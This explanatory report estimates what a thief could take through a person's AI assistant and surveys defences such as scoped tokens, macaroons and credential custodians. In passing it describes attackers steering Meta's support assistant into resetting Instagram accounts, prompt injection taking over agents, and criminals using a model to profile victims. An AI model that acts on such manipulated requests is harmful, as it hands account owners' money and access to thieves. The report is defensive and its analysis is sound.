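The gross loss is $13,000, of which $4,500 is never recovered. Transfers make up 62% of the gross loss but 89% of the unrecovered loss. Stopping the assistant from sending transfers would reduce her unrecovered loss to $500, while taking away its card would reduce it only to $4,000. Daily caps would reduce both losses, and a later section works through the same household with caps in place.

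Ruth's estimated loss depends heavily on how much of the transferred money she recovers. If she recovered 75% of it, she would lose $2,500, and if she recovered none, she would lose $8,500. She should therefore calculate the loss at several recovery rates. These calculations do not determine how much she is legally entitled to recover.

The gross loss matters too, because refunds take time. Until the bank pays, Ruth has no money in her account and no credit left on her card, and her rent may be due. The Identity Theft Resource Center surveyed 147 victims about financial effects. Victims whose personal information had been misused typically had three or four problems at once, such as unpaid bills and depleted savings.

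Ruth's $13,000 is about five times Javelin's mean for an account takeover because the formula assumes that the thief takes everything and the bank blocks nothing. British banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. They might stop less when the request comes from the customer's usual agent, but nobody has measured this. The $13,000 is therefore a worst case for these two powers, and it does not account for whether a thief would consider Ruth worth targeting.

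### Losses the formula leaves out

The thief could also harm Ruth in ways that don't appear on her bank statement, such as defrauding her contacts, copying her secrets, deleting her files or locking her out of her accounts. She can't put a reliable price on most of this, but she can write down how many contacts, secrets, files and accounts the agent could reach.

The number of further victims is roughly the number of messages sent times the share of recipients who comply. Suppose the thief writes to 200 of Ruth's contacts and asks each for $800. If 1% pay, two people lose a total of $1,600. If 5% pay, ten people lose a total of $8,000, which is more than Ruth's unrecovered loss.

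The share of recipients who comply is very uncertain. Response rates for ordinary scam emails are a poor guide, because the thief's messages come from Ruth's real address and can mention things that only she would know. The thief can also choose the recipients, and three messages to close relatives might bring in more money than 200 messages to everyone in her address book.

Sending more messages also makes it more likely that somebody phones Ruth. In Harrell and Thompson's survey, about 8% of people whose existing account was misused learned of it from family or friends. A careful thief might therefore empty the bank account before writing to her contacts. One thief can cause both losses, which is one reason to estimate them together.

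Losses to contacts are easy to miss in the statistics. When someone uses a woman's email account to trick her brother into sending money, the survey records her losses but not his. He may also find it harder to get his money back, because he made the payment himself. British banks returned about 61% of the money that customers had been tricked into sending in 2025, but gave refunds in almost all cases of card fraud.

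Copied secrets can cause losses long after the takeover. Ruth can change a stolen password but not her date of birth, and a thief could use a scan of her passport to open accounts in her name. Harrell and Thompson found that victims of this kind of fraud who lost money had a median loss of $1,000 and a mean loss of $3,360. Ruth can search her mail for words like "password" and "passport" to see what a thief would find. Some of it may belong to others, such as her employer.

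The harm from deleted data depends mainly on whether a copy exists that the agent can't reach. A folder that syncs between Ruth's laptop and her cloud storage isn't a backup, because a file deleted in one place usually disappears from the other. If the assistant can delete her only copies of family photographs, a takeover could cause a loss that a refund can't repair.

Losing access to one account can also mean losing access to others. Of the 239 sites that Li and colleagues examined, 136 let people log in through another company, such as Google or Facebook. If Ruth logs in to some sites with her Google account and a thief locks her out of it, she may lose access to those sites too until she recovers the account.

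Recovery usually takes little time, but some cases take much longer. Victims in Harrell and Thompson's survey who had resolved their financial or credit problems spent a median of one hour on them. Those who had suffered several types of identity theft and still had unresolved problems had already spent an average of about 15 hours. Results were worse in the Identity Theft Resource Center's survey, where only 9% of the people who had suffered any financial effect said their problem had been resolved. Everyone in that survey had sought help, so it probably includes more of the difficult cases.

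## Judging whether an attacker would target one person

Ruth could lose up to $13,000, but only if a thief targets her. Most thieves never will, because far more people use the internet than rob others on it. Some people fear that agents will lead thieves who used to steal in bulk to start picking out individuals. If they are right, ordinary people need the kind of protection that used to make sense only for the rich. To judge whether they are, Ruth needs to know why thieves ignored most people in the past and which of those reasons still hold.

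### Why thieves ignored most people

Many people neglect security advice and come to no harm. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley, then at Microsoft Research, attributes this to the cost of attacks. About two billion people were online at the time, so even two million attackers would have been outnumbered 1,000 to 1. Yet the standard advice was to block every possible attack, as if each user faced a determined attacker.

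A thief who wants money has to choose a victim, get into the account and turn that access into cash. The thief will keep doing this only if it pays on average:

**E{G} − C > 0**

E{G} is the expected gain from an attack, averaged over successes and failures, and C is its cost, including finding victims and getting the money out. A trick that takes $5,000 from one person in a thousand brings in $5 per attempt on average, so it loses money if each attempt takes an hour's work.

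One solution is to attack everybody. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the total cost:

**C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N)**

Bulk phishing is scalable because sending two million emails costs hardly more than sending one million. But an attack on millions of people is easy to notice, so defenders respond to it, and other thieves copy it and compete for the same money.

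Any attack that needs work on each victim is non-scalable, because the total work grows in proportion to the number of victims. Herley's examples include guessing a password from the name of someone's dog and the "Stuck in London" scam, in which a thief writes from a hijacked account to the victim's friends, pretending to be stranded and short of money. Ruth's thief did much the same to her brother.

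A thief who does this kind of work has to choose victims well. Call a person viable if the attack would succeed on them and bring in more than it costs. Let d be the fraction of the population that is viable, and T the fraction of attacks that must pay for the thief to break even. The thief can't see who is viable and has to go by signs such as a person's job or address. If tp is the share of viable people who show the signs, and fp is the share of everyone else who shows them, the thief needs

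**tp / fp ≥ T / d**

In Herley's example, 1 person in 10,000 is viable and 1 attack in 20 must pay. T/d is 0.05 ÷ 0.0001 = 500, so the signs must be 500 times more common among viable people than among the rest.

A population of one million would contain 100 viable people. Suppose the signs identify 50 of them, along with 1 in 1,000 of everybody else. The thief attacks about 1,050 people to find those 50, a rate close to the 1 in 20 needed. The other 50 viable people escape because nothing about them stands out.

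Few tests are that good. For mammograms, which doctors have refined over decades, Herley gives a ratio of about 14.5. A thief also faces a circular problem, because learning which signs matter requires many past victims.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) adds that targeted attackers need value to be visible and concentrated in a few people. A stranger can't see how much money Ruth has, or what she lets her assistant do with it, until they get into her account.

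### Why stolen passwords were worth so little

Herley also argues that access to an account seldom leads to money. Attackers took over the journalist Matt Honan's Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several devices. Honan felt fortunate that they hadn't used his email to get into his bank. Herley thinks Honan almost certainly overestimated the financial loss he had escaped, because anyone trying to make money from that access would probably have been disappointed.

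Florêncio and Herley, in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, explain why. US banks refund consumers for most unauthorised transfers. If it were easy to send money in a way that nobody could trace or reverse, any dishonest customer could move their savings to another account of their own, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks couldn't survive that, so they must be able to reverse most transfers that need only a password.

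Thieves get round this with a money mule, a person who receives stolen money in their account and passes it on in a form that is hard to reverse. Many mules think they have a real work-from-home job as a "clearing agent" for a foreign firm.

In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief with a stolen password uses the victim's online bill payments to send $9,000 to a mule. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends the thief $8,100 by Western Union. When the victim notices, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule.

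| | Before anyone notices | After the refund and reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Bank | $0 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief has really stolen from the money mule. If the mule can't repay the money, a bank may never recover it.

The supply of mules, rather than the supply of passwords, therefore limits how much thieves can steal. Most mules handle a single transfer, while researchers who watched one network of infected computers for ten days found 8,310 stolen bank passwords. In a 2010 report, the network equipment maker Cisco put the ratio of stolen credentials to available mules as high as 10,000 to 1. That shortage of mules would explain why thieves offered credentials for sale at 5% or less of the money in the accounts instead of emptying the accounts themselves.

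Florêncio and Herley's *Phishing and Money Mules* found the same pattern in the companies phishers imitated. In 2007, 40% of phishing sites imitated PayPal, which handled $12 billion in payments that year. The four largest US investment firms together attracted less than 1%, though Fidelity alone managed $1.3 trillion. Fidelity's login was no stronger than PayPal's, but money could leave PayPal much more easily because its business was letting strangers pay each other. By that standard, an assistant that can pay anyone is a better target than one that can only view a large balance.

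Florêncio and Herley's argument covers only US consumers' bank accounts and works less well for businesses. They list five organisations from which thieves took about $5 million, of which banks blocked or reversed about $4 million. In a blog reply, *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, jabenninghoff objects that they cite the transfers banks reversed but ignore those banks couldn't. He also agrees with the journalist Brian Krebs that small and mid-size businesses are liable for these losses and have lost a lot of money. If Ruth's assistant could pay from a company account, the mule argument gives her little reassurance.

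### What instant payments and cryptocurrency have changed

The argument is also well over a decade old, and it depends on banks having time to reverse a transfer. An instant payment reaches the mule within seconds, and the mule may be able to pass it on before anyone notices. Instant payments therefore make each mule more useful, but the thief still has to find one.

Cryptocurrency makes a bigger difference. If the victim already holds some and the agent can send it, the thief needs no money mule, because no bank can reverse the transfer. This may be why the malicious OpenClaw add-ons targeted people who trade cryptocurrency.

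If the victim's money is in a bank, the thief can send it to a cryptocurrency exchange and buy coins. To do this, the thief needs an exchange account that isn't traceable to them. Florêncio and Herley thought accounts in false names were hard to get because US banks required government identification and a branch visit. Cryptocurrency exchanges also check identity, but they do it online, where software can attempt the check.

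Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used bots to open accounts at exchanges and marketplaces, pass their identity checks and keep the verified accounts for later use. Anthropic doesn't report how many accounts there were or how much money passed through them, so it is hard to know how much this matters yet. If this automation becomes cheap and reliable, it will help thieves more than any improvement in stealing passwords.

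Getting money out still seems difficult. The FBI's recovery team froze more than half of the money it pursued in 2025, even though many of the thieves probably knew about cryptocurrency.

A thief can use Ruth's agent to order a transfer in a second, but the bank can reverse that transfer as easily as one Ruth typed herself. The agent helps the thief more when it can reach payments that are already hard to reverse, such as transfers from a cryptocurrency wallet. The $800 from her brother is also hard to reverse, because he sends it himself and it looks to his bank like a payment to his sister.

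### What language models change

Herley's non-scalable attacks are expensive because a person has to do the work. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models can do it instead. Until now, an attacker could make one crude attack on millions of people or a careful attack on a rich target, but could hardly ever attack millions of people carefully. Ransomware, for example, locks every victim's files and demands payment because studying each victim would cost too much, even though many would pay more to keep a secret than to get their files back.

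Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. They searched the emails for passwords with a language model and with a conventional tool that companies use to detect leaks of sensitive data.

| | Passwords found | Share of its finds that were real | Cost for all the emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional tool | About 300 | Just under 70% | $1.50 |
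| Language model | Over 600 | Over 95% | $60–100 |

The model found twice as many passwords for at least 40 times the price. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the model was the better choice if a password was worth more than $0.40. Its cost averaged between $0.40 and $0.67 per person across the 150 employees.

Models could also find things that a pattern search would miss. Given all of each employee's emails at once, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague, which a thief could use for blackmail. Analyzing the emails this way was much more expensive, at several thousand dollars for the whole collection, or roughly $20 or more per employee. In another test, the models extracted relatives' dates of birth and addresses from pictures of documents among 540 photos from one researcher's phone.

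Language was also less of an obstacle for the model. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails, the conventional tool found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, while the model's results varied by no more than 6% across ten languages. Having mail in Bengali may once have made someone a little safer from automated searches, but it no longer does.

These results date from May 2025, and both the models and their prices have changed since. Prices were already falling fast. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini beat the original GPT-4 at finding passwords for less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. But people emailed passwords much more freely in Enron's day, so a modern mailbox would probably contain fewer. The experiment gives a good estimate of what it costs to read someone's mail by machine. Thieves have always found it harder to turn what they read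 into money, and the experiment didn't test how often they could.

### When reading every account starts to pay

An invented example shows how much the cost of reading accounts matters. A thief has 10,000 stolen assistant accounts. One in 200 would yield $2,000 after the mule's commission and other costs of getting the money out. The rest would yield nothing, and the thief can't tell which are which without reading them. The mean gain is $2,000 ÷ 200, or $10 per account, before the cost of reading.

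Reading each account costs $20 if a person does it and $0.50 if a model does, and the $0.50 figure is in line with the Enron test. In the last row of the table, a spending cap cuts the yield of a good account from $2,000 to $80.

| | Mean gain per account | Cost per account | Result for 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by hand, no cap | $10.00 | $20.00 | $100,000 loss |
| Read by machine, no cap | $10.00 | $0.50 | $95,000 profit |
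| Read by machine, with cap | $0.40 | $0.50 | $1,000 loss |

Herley's ratio, T/d, leads to the same answer. T is the share of attacks that must succeed for the thief to break even, and d is the share of accounts that are viable. An attack by hand costs $20 and a success brings $2,000, so T is 1 in 100. Since 1 account in 200 is viable, T/d is 2, and the thief needs signs that are twice as common among viable accounts as among the rest. By machine, T is only 1 in 4,000 and T/d falls to 0.05. When the ratio is below 1, the thief can read every account without choosing among them.

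The cap makes the attack unprofitable again, but only narrowly. T/d is now 1.25, so the thief could profit again with signs only slightly better than chance. Skipping every account with no payment method connected might be enough. A fall in the cost of reading from $0.50 to $0.30 would also make the attack profitable. A cap that leaves the thief $20 would be much safer than one that leaves $80.

Caps also have to be common to deter thieves. The thief decides whether to read the batch based on the average gain per account, which Ruth's own cap barely affects. If only half of the good accounts had caps, the average gain would be $5.20 and the thief would read the whole batch, including Ruth's account. Her cap would still limit her loss, but for caps to deter thieves, the companies that make assistants would have to set them by default.

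The supply of mules could also limit the thief. The batch contains 50 good accounts, and a thief with mules for only ten of them would take $20,000 instead of $100,000. The thief would still make a $15,000 profit after spending $5,000 to read the whole batch. If the accounts differed in value, the thief would choose the ten most valuable. So when mules are scarce, cheap reading may not add many victims, but it makes the victims more likely to be the people with the most to lose.

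### What criminals have done with AI so far

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the best broad survey of criminals' habits. It studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, and found plenty of interest in AI but little evidence that it had changed how criminals operate. Unskilled criminals got more use from ready-made scripts than from AI coding tools. AI mainly affected trades that were already highly automated, such as social media bots and manipulating search results, and some forms of romance scam.

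Hughes and colleagues also list cashing out, administration and customer support among the dull jobs that criminals have to automate before they can grow. That agrees with Florêncio and Herley. However, the evidence from Hughes and colleagues covers the forums rather than organised crime groups or states, and it appeared in March 2026, before the largest thefts by AI agents came to light.

Romance scams are the best evidence for Carlini and colleagues' view, because they used to need hours of conversation with each victim. Anthropic (2025) found a Telegram bot that wrote emotionally skilful replies for romance scammers and had more than 10,000 users a month. A thief could use the same kind of tool to answer Ruth's brother when he writes back with questions. Herley cites an estimate that the "Stuck in London" scam earned thieves only about $10 million worldwide, and the labour it took was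 surely one reason.

Anthropic also caught someone active on a Russian-speaking forum using Claude to choose victims. This person gave Claude files that infostealers had collected. Claude sorted the websites each victim visited into categories, ranked the victim's interests by how often they visited each kind of site, and built a profile. The stolen data gave the attacker signs that Herley's thief would have struggled to find.

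The criminal picked targets only after the malware had infected their computers. Anthropic doesn't report that the profiles led to a theft, so the case shows that a criminal tried to sort victims this way, but not that doing so made money.

### Bulk theft has become cheaper too

AI would push thieves towards individuals only if it helped with individual attacks more than with bulk ones. So far it has helped a great deal with bulk theft.

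In *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, Sela (2026), who works for the security company Gambit, reconstructed one campaign from the attacker's own server. Starting in July 2026, a single operator ran three open-source AI agents against hundreds of online retailers. The agents did most of the work, and the operator typed only a few short prompts per target. Between September 10 and 15, the operator launched 105 attack projects and broke into at least 27 companies to some degree.

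The operator took at least 600,000 unexpired card records from just two companies. A completed scan of a target cost $25.46 on average, and Sela estimates that the whole campaign cost between $12,000 and $18,000 in AI fees. That is 2 to 3 cents per card. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 79% of the cards belonged to Americans. The operator did not choose any of the cardholders, who lost their card details because of where they had shopped.

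A similar case followed within weeks. Paganini (2026), in *737,793 Payment Cards Found on Server Linked to AI-Assisted Attacks*, reports that the security company SOCRadar found stolen cards, this time taken from payment processors. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) adds that, according to SOCRadar, the attack cost about $3 per target and 400,250 of the cards had not expired. SOCRadar had not seen the cards on sale. Perhaps the thief hadn't had time to sell them, but we would also expect this if stealing cards has become much easier than using them.

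These prices make bulk theft hard to beat. In the invented example, reading accounts by machine returned $20 for every dollar spent. A thief who pays 3 cents for a card record would match that return by getting 60 cents for each one, before the cost of testing and selling it. A thief with a few thousand dollars to spend might reasonably prefer the cards.

Stolen card numbers are a fairly mild problem for Ruth, since card companies refund nearly all such fraud and a card number doesn't let anyone use her assistant. A break-in at a company that stores agents' tokens is worse because the thief gets many tokens at once and each may be valuable, as in the Context.ai breach.

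AI can also speed up this kind of theft. Anthropic's 2026 report describes criminals, probably affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group, who broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In these operations, they tested the credentials they found and graded them by resale value. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical. The victims were companies, but the same method could also be used on a firm that makes personal assistants.

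Attackers still steal in bulk, and AI has made that cheaper, so the claim that agents move them from bulk breaches to chosen individuals is mostly wrong about how they get in. It is closer to the truth about what happens next, because it is now practical for a thief to look at each victim and decide what to do with them. There is some evidence of thieves sorting victims this way, but no published case yet of one who worked through a batch of personal assistants and used the most valuable ones to steal everything they could.

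### Judging one person's position

Anyone assessing Ruth's risk should first ask whether somebody might attack her for reasons other than money. Herley's calculations don't apply to a former partner, a stalker or a government, who already know whom they want and may not care how much effort it takes. Anthropic's 2026 report describes one such attacker, whose methods match those of a Russian state espionage group. The attacker linked victims' WhatsApp accounts to browsers it controlled, turned off read receipts so that the victims wouldn't notice, and copied their conversations. The targets included at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials. For a private person, a former partner who still knows the password is a much more likely danger. Someone with such a former partner should assume that an attacker will make the effort, whatever the accounts are worth.

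Whether a thief who wants money would target someone also depends on what a stranger can see about them. People who talk online about their cryptocurrency are easy to pick out, and so are people whose job title suggests that they approve a company's payments. Neither applies to Ruth. Her neighbours may guess that she is well off, but a thief looking through a million people has no reason to single her out. It is therefore very unlikely that anyone will target her account in particular.

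Her chance of having tokens stolen in a bulk theft has little to do with who she is. It depends on which companies hold tokens for her accounts, how well they guard them, and whether malware gets onto her laptop. Nobody has published a rate for this, so she can't estimate her odds. She can reduce the number of companies that hold her tokens, and otherwise plan as though a theft will happen at some point.

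By Ruth's own figures, a thief's software would find an assistant that can send transfers from a bank account holding $8,000. If her bank blocked 70% of the attempted theft, as British banks did in 2025, and a mule kept a tenth of whatever got through, the thief could expect about $2,160. Checking her account would have cost the thief 50 cents, and it would be among the 1 in 200 accounts worth robbing in the example.

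If the assistant couldn't send transfers at all, the thief could use only Ruth's credit card. The thief might still want up to $5,000 of goods, but would need a delivery address and a buyer, and the card company might cancel the order before it shipped. Ruth can decide what the credentials in her account allow, even though she can do little about whether a thief's software reads it.

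## Narrowing what each credential permits

A thief can use a stolen credential only for what the service lets its holder do. If Ruth's assistant held a token that could only pay one builder's invoice, a thief who copied it could do nothing but pay that invoice. The tokens assistants hold today permit far more, partly because most services offer only broad permissions.

### Why ordinary scopes are too broad

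A scope usually specifies only a kind of action, such as sending mail or making payments, without limiting the recipients or amounts. Ruth may have connected her mailbox only so that the assistant could write to the builder, but the mail provider has no record of that and will send any message that comes with a valid token.

An agent's credential can omit limits that the owner stated clearly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The software records the permitted text and recipient correctly, but then obtains a credential that permits sending mail without those limits. The mail service can confirm that the credential is genuine, but it would also deliver the summary to Bob.

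They express the requirement as a formula:

**α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧**

P is the policy the owner approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that put it into practice. E is everything those credentials and checks would let through, and α translates that into the policy's terms. The formula requires that the owner has approved everything the credential makes possible. An agent that has never misused its token can still fail this test, because the test covers anything that could be done with the token. This is the right standard for theft because a thief won't behave like the agent.

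A capability-scoped token comes much closer to meeting it. It permits only named actions on named resources, within stated limits on amount, recipient and time. Suppose Ruth owes the builder $1,200 and wants the assistant to pay.

| | Ordinary scope | Capability-scoped token |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Make payments | Make a bank transfer |
| Resource | Any account she connected | Her checking account |
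| Recipient | Anyone | The builder's account number |
| Amount | Whatever the bank allows | Up to $1,200 |
| Expiry | When she revokes it | Friday at 6 p.m. |
| Number of uses | Unlimited | One |

A thief who stole a token with the ordinary scope could send all $8,000 in the account to a money mule, while one who stole the narrow token could only pay Ruth's builder. Most of that protection comes from restricting the recipient, since a token that restricted only the amount would still let the thief take $1,200. If the token restricted only the recipient, the thief could send the builder all $8,000, and Ruth would have to ask for most of it back.

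The recipient limit works only if the account number comes from a reliable source. If the assistant copies the number from an invoice that a thief has altered, the token will allow payment to the thief's account. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that settles a choice within a grant from information that would widen the grant. The assistant may get Alice's address from a trusted directory, but a request in a document to copy Bob does not authorize the assistant to add him. Ruth should pick the builder from the payees already saved at her bank.

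Limiting how many times a token can be used requires a record outside the token, because one copy of a token doesn't show how often another copy has been used. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates the purchase to two other agents, each with permission to buy one. Each agent stays within its own limit, but together they buy two items.

Lost replies cause a similar problem. If a payment goes through but the reply is lost, the software may time out, assume the payment failed, and restore the allowance. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats a budget as credits that only one worker can hold at a time. The paper's tests, some of which crashed real programs partway through, caught versions of the software that gave refunds after a timeout. Reviewers of a "single use" token should ask which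 computer keeps the count and what it does when it gets no reply.

### Making a copied token fail elsewhere

The simplest way to limit a credential is to make it expire soon. An access token that lasts an hour is worthless to a thief who finds it in an old log the next day. But a thief can order a transfer in seconds, so a short lifetime protects better against slow harm, such as reading someone's mail for weeks, than against quick theft. It also provides little protection if the thief has the refresh token.

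Limiting a token's lifetime works best when the token also covers only one job. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* recommends that a token issued to summarise a customer's open support tickets not work for refunding the customer's last order.

A token can also name the one service that should accept it, in a field called the audience. Other services then refuse it. Without this check, a dishonest shop that received the assistant's token could try it at Ruth's bank. The more services an agent deals with, the more likely one of them is dishonest or has an intruder.

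Binding a token to a key protects against a wider range of thefts. The token identifies a public key, and the agent's software signs each request with the matching private key. The service refuses requests without a valid signature, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it from another computer. The usual method for OAuth tokens is DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession").

This depends on where the private key is stored. In the OpenClaw infection that Hudson Rock reported, the malware copied the device's private key along with the gateway token. It could not have copied a key held in a security chip that signs requests but never releases the key. Malware on a running computer might still get the chip to sign its requests, but only until the owner removed the malware.

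Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) object more broadly in *SUDP* that although key binding stops outsiders from using a token, the agent can still use it repeatedly, and so can anyone who takes control of the agent, for example by prompt injection.

### Requesting exact permission and recording who acts

OAuth already has a way to ask for something narrower than a scope. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, add a field called `authorization_details`, which carries precise limits in a form that software can check. A late draft from the IETF (2022) gives the example of a request to transfer 45 euros to Merchant A. Adapted to Ruth's invoice, the core of a request looks like this:

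```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": {
    "currency": "USD",
    "amount": "1200.00"
  },
  "creditorName": "Ruth's builder",
  "creditorAccount": { "number": "..." }
}
```

The bank can show Ruth these details when it asks for her approval, then issue a token that covers only this payment. The example has no field for the number of uses, so the bank would have to add one or limit the token to one use through its own rules.

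Each kind of request has its own fields. In *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, Zehavi (2026) points out that the standard gives software no way to look up which fields a service expects, so the two sides have to agree on them beforehand. Zehavi proposes a way to look them up and an error message that identifies what was missing. Until something like this is common, a company whose assistant connects to hundreds of services has a strong reason to keep asking for plain scopes.

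A separate standard, *RFC 8693* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, deals with who is acting. It defines how software can exchange one token for another. Descope's *oauth token exchange* explains that the new token depends on which tokens the software presents. If the assistant presents only Ruth's token, the new one identifies only Ruth, which the standard calls impersonation. If the assistant also presents its own token, the server can issue one that identifies both of them, which the standard calls delegation.

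With delegation, Ruth's bank could apply separate rules to the assistant and see in its logs which payments the assistant had made. Ruth's original token can also specify who may exchange it.

Recording a chain of agents doesn't limit what each one can do. Muruaga (2026) notes in *Bounded Agents* that the standard can list everyone who handled a request but doesn't reduce permissions each time one agent passes work to another. Otsuka and colleagues likewise rate OAuth as good at one handover but weak at a series of them. The records also may not match, since McGuinness (2026) says in a draft proposal, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent delegation relationships across token formats.

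### Macaroons, which holders can only narrow

Exchanging a token means contacting the server that issued it. Anyone who holds a macaroon, a kind of token introduced in 2014, can add restrictions to it without contacting the issuer, but can't remove any.

It relies on a function called HMAC, which combines a secret and a piece of text into a short code. Anyone with the secret and the text can compute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the secret. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, use macaroons to pass permissions between agents. Here is the same construction with Ruth's mailbox:

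| Who acts | Text in the macaroon | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| The mail provider creates it | grant 123 | s₀ = HMAC(root secret, "grant 123") |
| Ruth's assistant restricts it | grant 123; read only | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read only") |
| The assistant restricts it again for an invoice-checking agent | grant 123; read only; sender = builder | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "sender = builder") |

Each version carries only its latest signature, so the invoice agent receives s₂. A thief who steals its macaroon and deletes "sender = builder" needs s₁ to match the remaining text, but can't compute s₁ from s₂. The provider, which alone knows the root secret, recalculates the chain from the text and refuses the request if the signatures differ. The invoice agent could still add "before 6 p.m." by computing HMAC(s₂, "before 6 p.m.").

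However, narrowing a copy leaves the original as broad as before. Ruth's assistant still has the version that ends in s₀, and a thief who steals it can read and do everything the original grant allowed. To limit the main assistant's own macaroon, the issuer has to add the restrictions before handing it over.

Veski and colleagues narrow credentials automatically. When a user makes a request, a small model on the login server compares it with descriptions of all available permissions, picks the most relevant ones, and writes them into the macaroon. In tests on systems with more than 3,100 functions, the model found exactly the right set for over 90% of requests, in under 17 milliseconds. Compared with giving agents everything the user could do, this method removed 99.5% of the unnecessary permissions. Narrowing a macaroon was also 30 times faster than exchanging a token.

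These figures are impressive for containing an agent's mistakes, but they are weaker evidence of protection against theft. Veski and colleagues assume that the agents' own code isn't malicious. Their method also fits the permissions to the request, so a thief in Ruth's account who asked for a transfer would get permission to make one if Ruth herself was allowed to.

### A delegation that the owner signs

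In South and colleagues' January 2025 proposal, the owner signs the grant of authority. Ruth first logs in with an identity provider, such as her email provider, and gets a token that identifies her. She then registers her assistant there, which produces a second token that describes the assistant. Finally, she signs a delegation token that contains a digital fingerprint of each of the other two, lists what the assistant may do, and gives either an expiry time or a place to check whether she has revoked the permission.

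A shop that trusts the identity provider can check all three tokens before it accepts an order. The delegation token can also include the purpose of the task and an address where the shop can report what the assistant did.

The limits on the assistant's authority now depend on Ruth's signing key. If she keeps it on the laptop that runs the assistant, malware there might use it to sign a broader delegation in her name.

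South and colleagues also advise against relying on limits written in ordinary language, because a phrase like "private emails" can mean different things in different contexts. They suggest having a language model turn the owner's plain-language rule into a formal list of permitted files or accounts, which the owner then checks. The service enforces the list, so the limit holds even if an attacker later deceives the agent.

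Yu and colleagues object that this design, like most others for agents, still gives the agent a reusable credential. They would rather not give it one at all.

### Keeping credentials with a custodian

An agent can leak any credential it holds. Yu and colleagues cite an audit of 17,022 agent skills, 520 of which leaked credentials. Their alternative is a custodian, a separate program that holds the credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf:

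1. The agent proposes an operation. The proposal names the credential, the action and its limits, the recipient of any exported secret, an expiry time and a number of uses.
2. Ruth's own device shows her the proposal, and she approves it with a passkey.
3. The passkey signs that exact proposal together with a one-time code. It also produces a key that unlocks the stored credentials.
4. The custodian checks the signature, unlocks the credentials, carries out the operation and returns only the result to the agent.

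If the agent changes the amount after Ruth approves it, the signature no longer matches and the custodian refuses the request. The key that decrypts the custodian's files comes from Ruth's passkey, so an intruder who copied the files would get only encrypted data. This encryption would have helped the users of Context.ai, whose tokens an intruder probably took from the company's servers.

The cryptography adds almost no delay. A call through the custodian took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary call. However, the test used software in place of a real passkey, so it did not include the time a person spends reading and approving the request. Yu and colleagues list the burden of approvals under realistic use as an open question.

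They acknowledge five remaining weaknesses:

- An attacker who controls the custodian while it works can read the credentials. It unlocks all of an owner's stored secrets in order to use one.
- An attacker who controls the passkey can approve anything.
- A passkey that Ruth registered long ago but never used keeps its original unlocking key, so an old leak stays dangerous.
- Using any one passkey briefly exposes the unlocking keys of the others to the custodian.
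- If Ruth approves a harmful request that the screen describes correctly, the custodian will carry it out.

The first weakness is the most serious in practice. Meta's Muse also keeps tokens away from the agent, in a program called Sentinel, but NebuSec's attack reached Sentinel. Yu and colleagues recommend running the custodian inside protected hardware.

Owners can also give up some of the protection for convenience. Ruth could approve unlimited inbox reads until the end of the month so the assistant can work while she sleeps. Until that grant expired, the custodian would need to keep the means of unlocking her credentials, and a thief who controlled the agent could read her inbox.

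### Harmless permissions that combine

Two permissions that each look safe can together give access to another account. Suppose Ruth's assistant can read her mail and fill in forms on websites. Although neither permission refers to the site where she stores her photos, the assistant can go there, click "forgot password", and use the link that arrives in her inbox to get into her account.

Attackers used a similar combination to take over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts in 2026. According to Stack Overflow, they asked Meta's AI support assistant to add an email address they controlled to someone else's account, then to send a password reset to that address. Meta had allowed the assistant to do both. A separate part of the system was supposed to check that the email address belonged to the account, but the check never ran. The attack continued for about six weeks.

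Meta operated that assistant, so no account owner could have narrowed its permissions. But the case shows that permission to add a recovery address can be as powerful as the password, and anyone who grants an agent access to account settings should treat that permission like a password.

Muruaga's design for companies deals with combinations by putting a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway records what the agent has done in the current session and blocks any action that would complete a banned combination. For example, an agent that has read a confidential document can't then email someone outside the company. The gateway also keeps running totals, such as the number of irreversible actions, and blocks the third transfer if the limit is two.

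Each agent's scope has four parts: the resources it may use (R), the actions it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations it may not perform (X). When one agent passes work to another, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the scope for the second agent's role:

**S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)**

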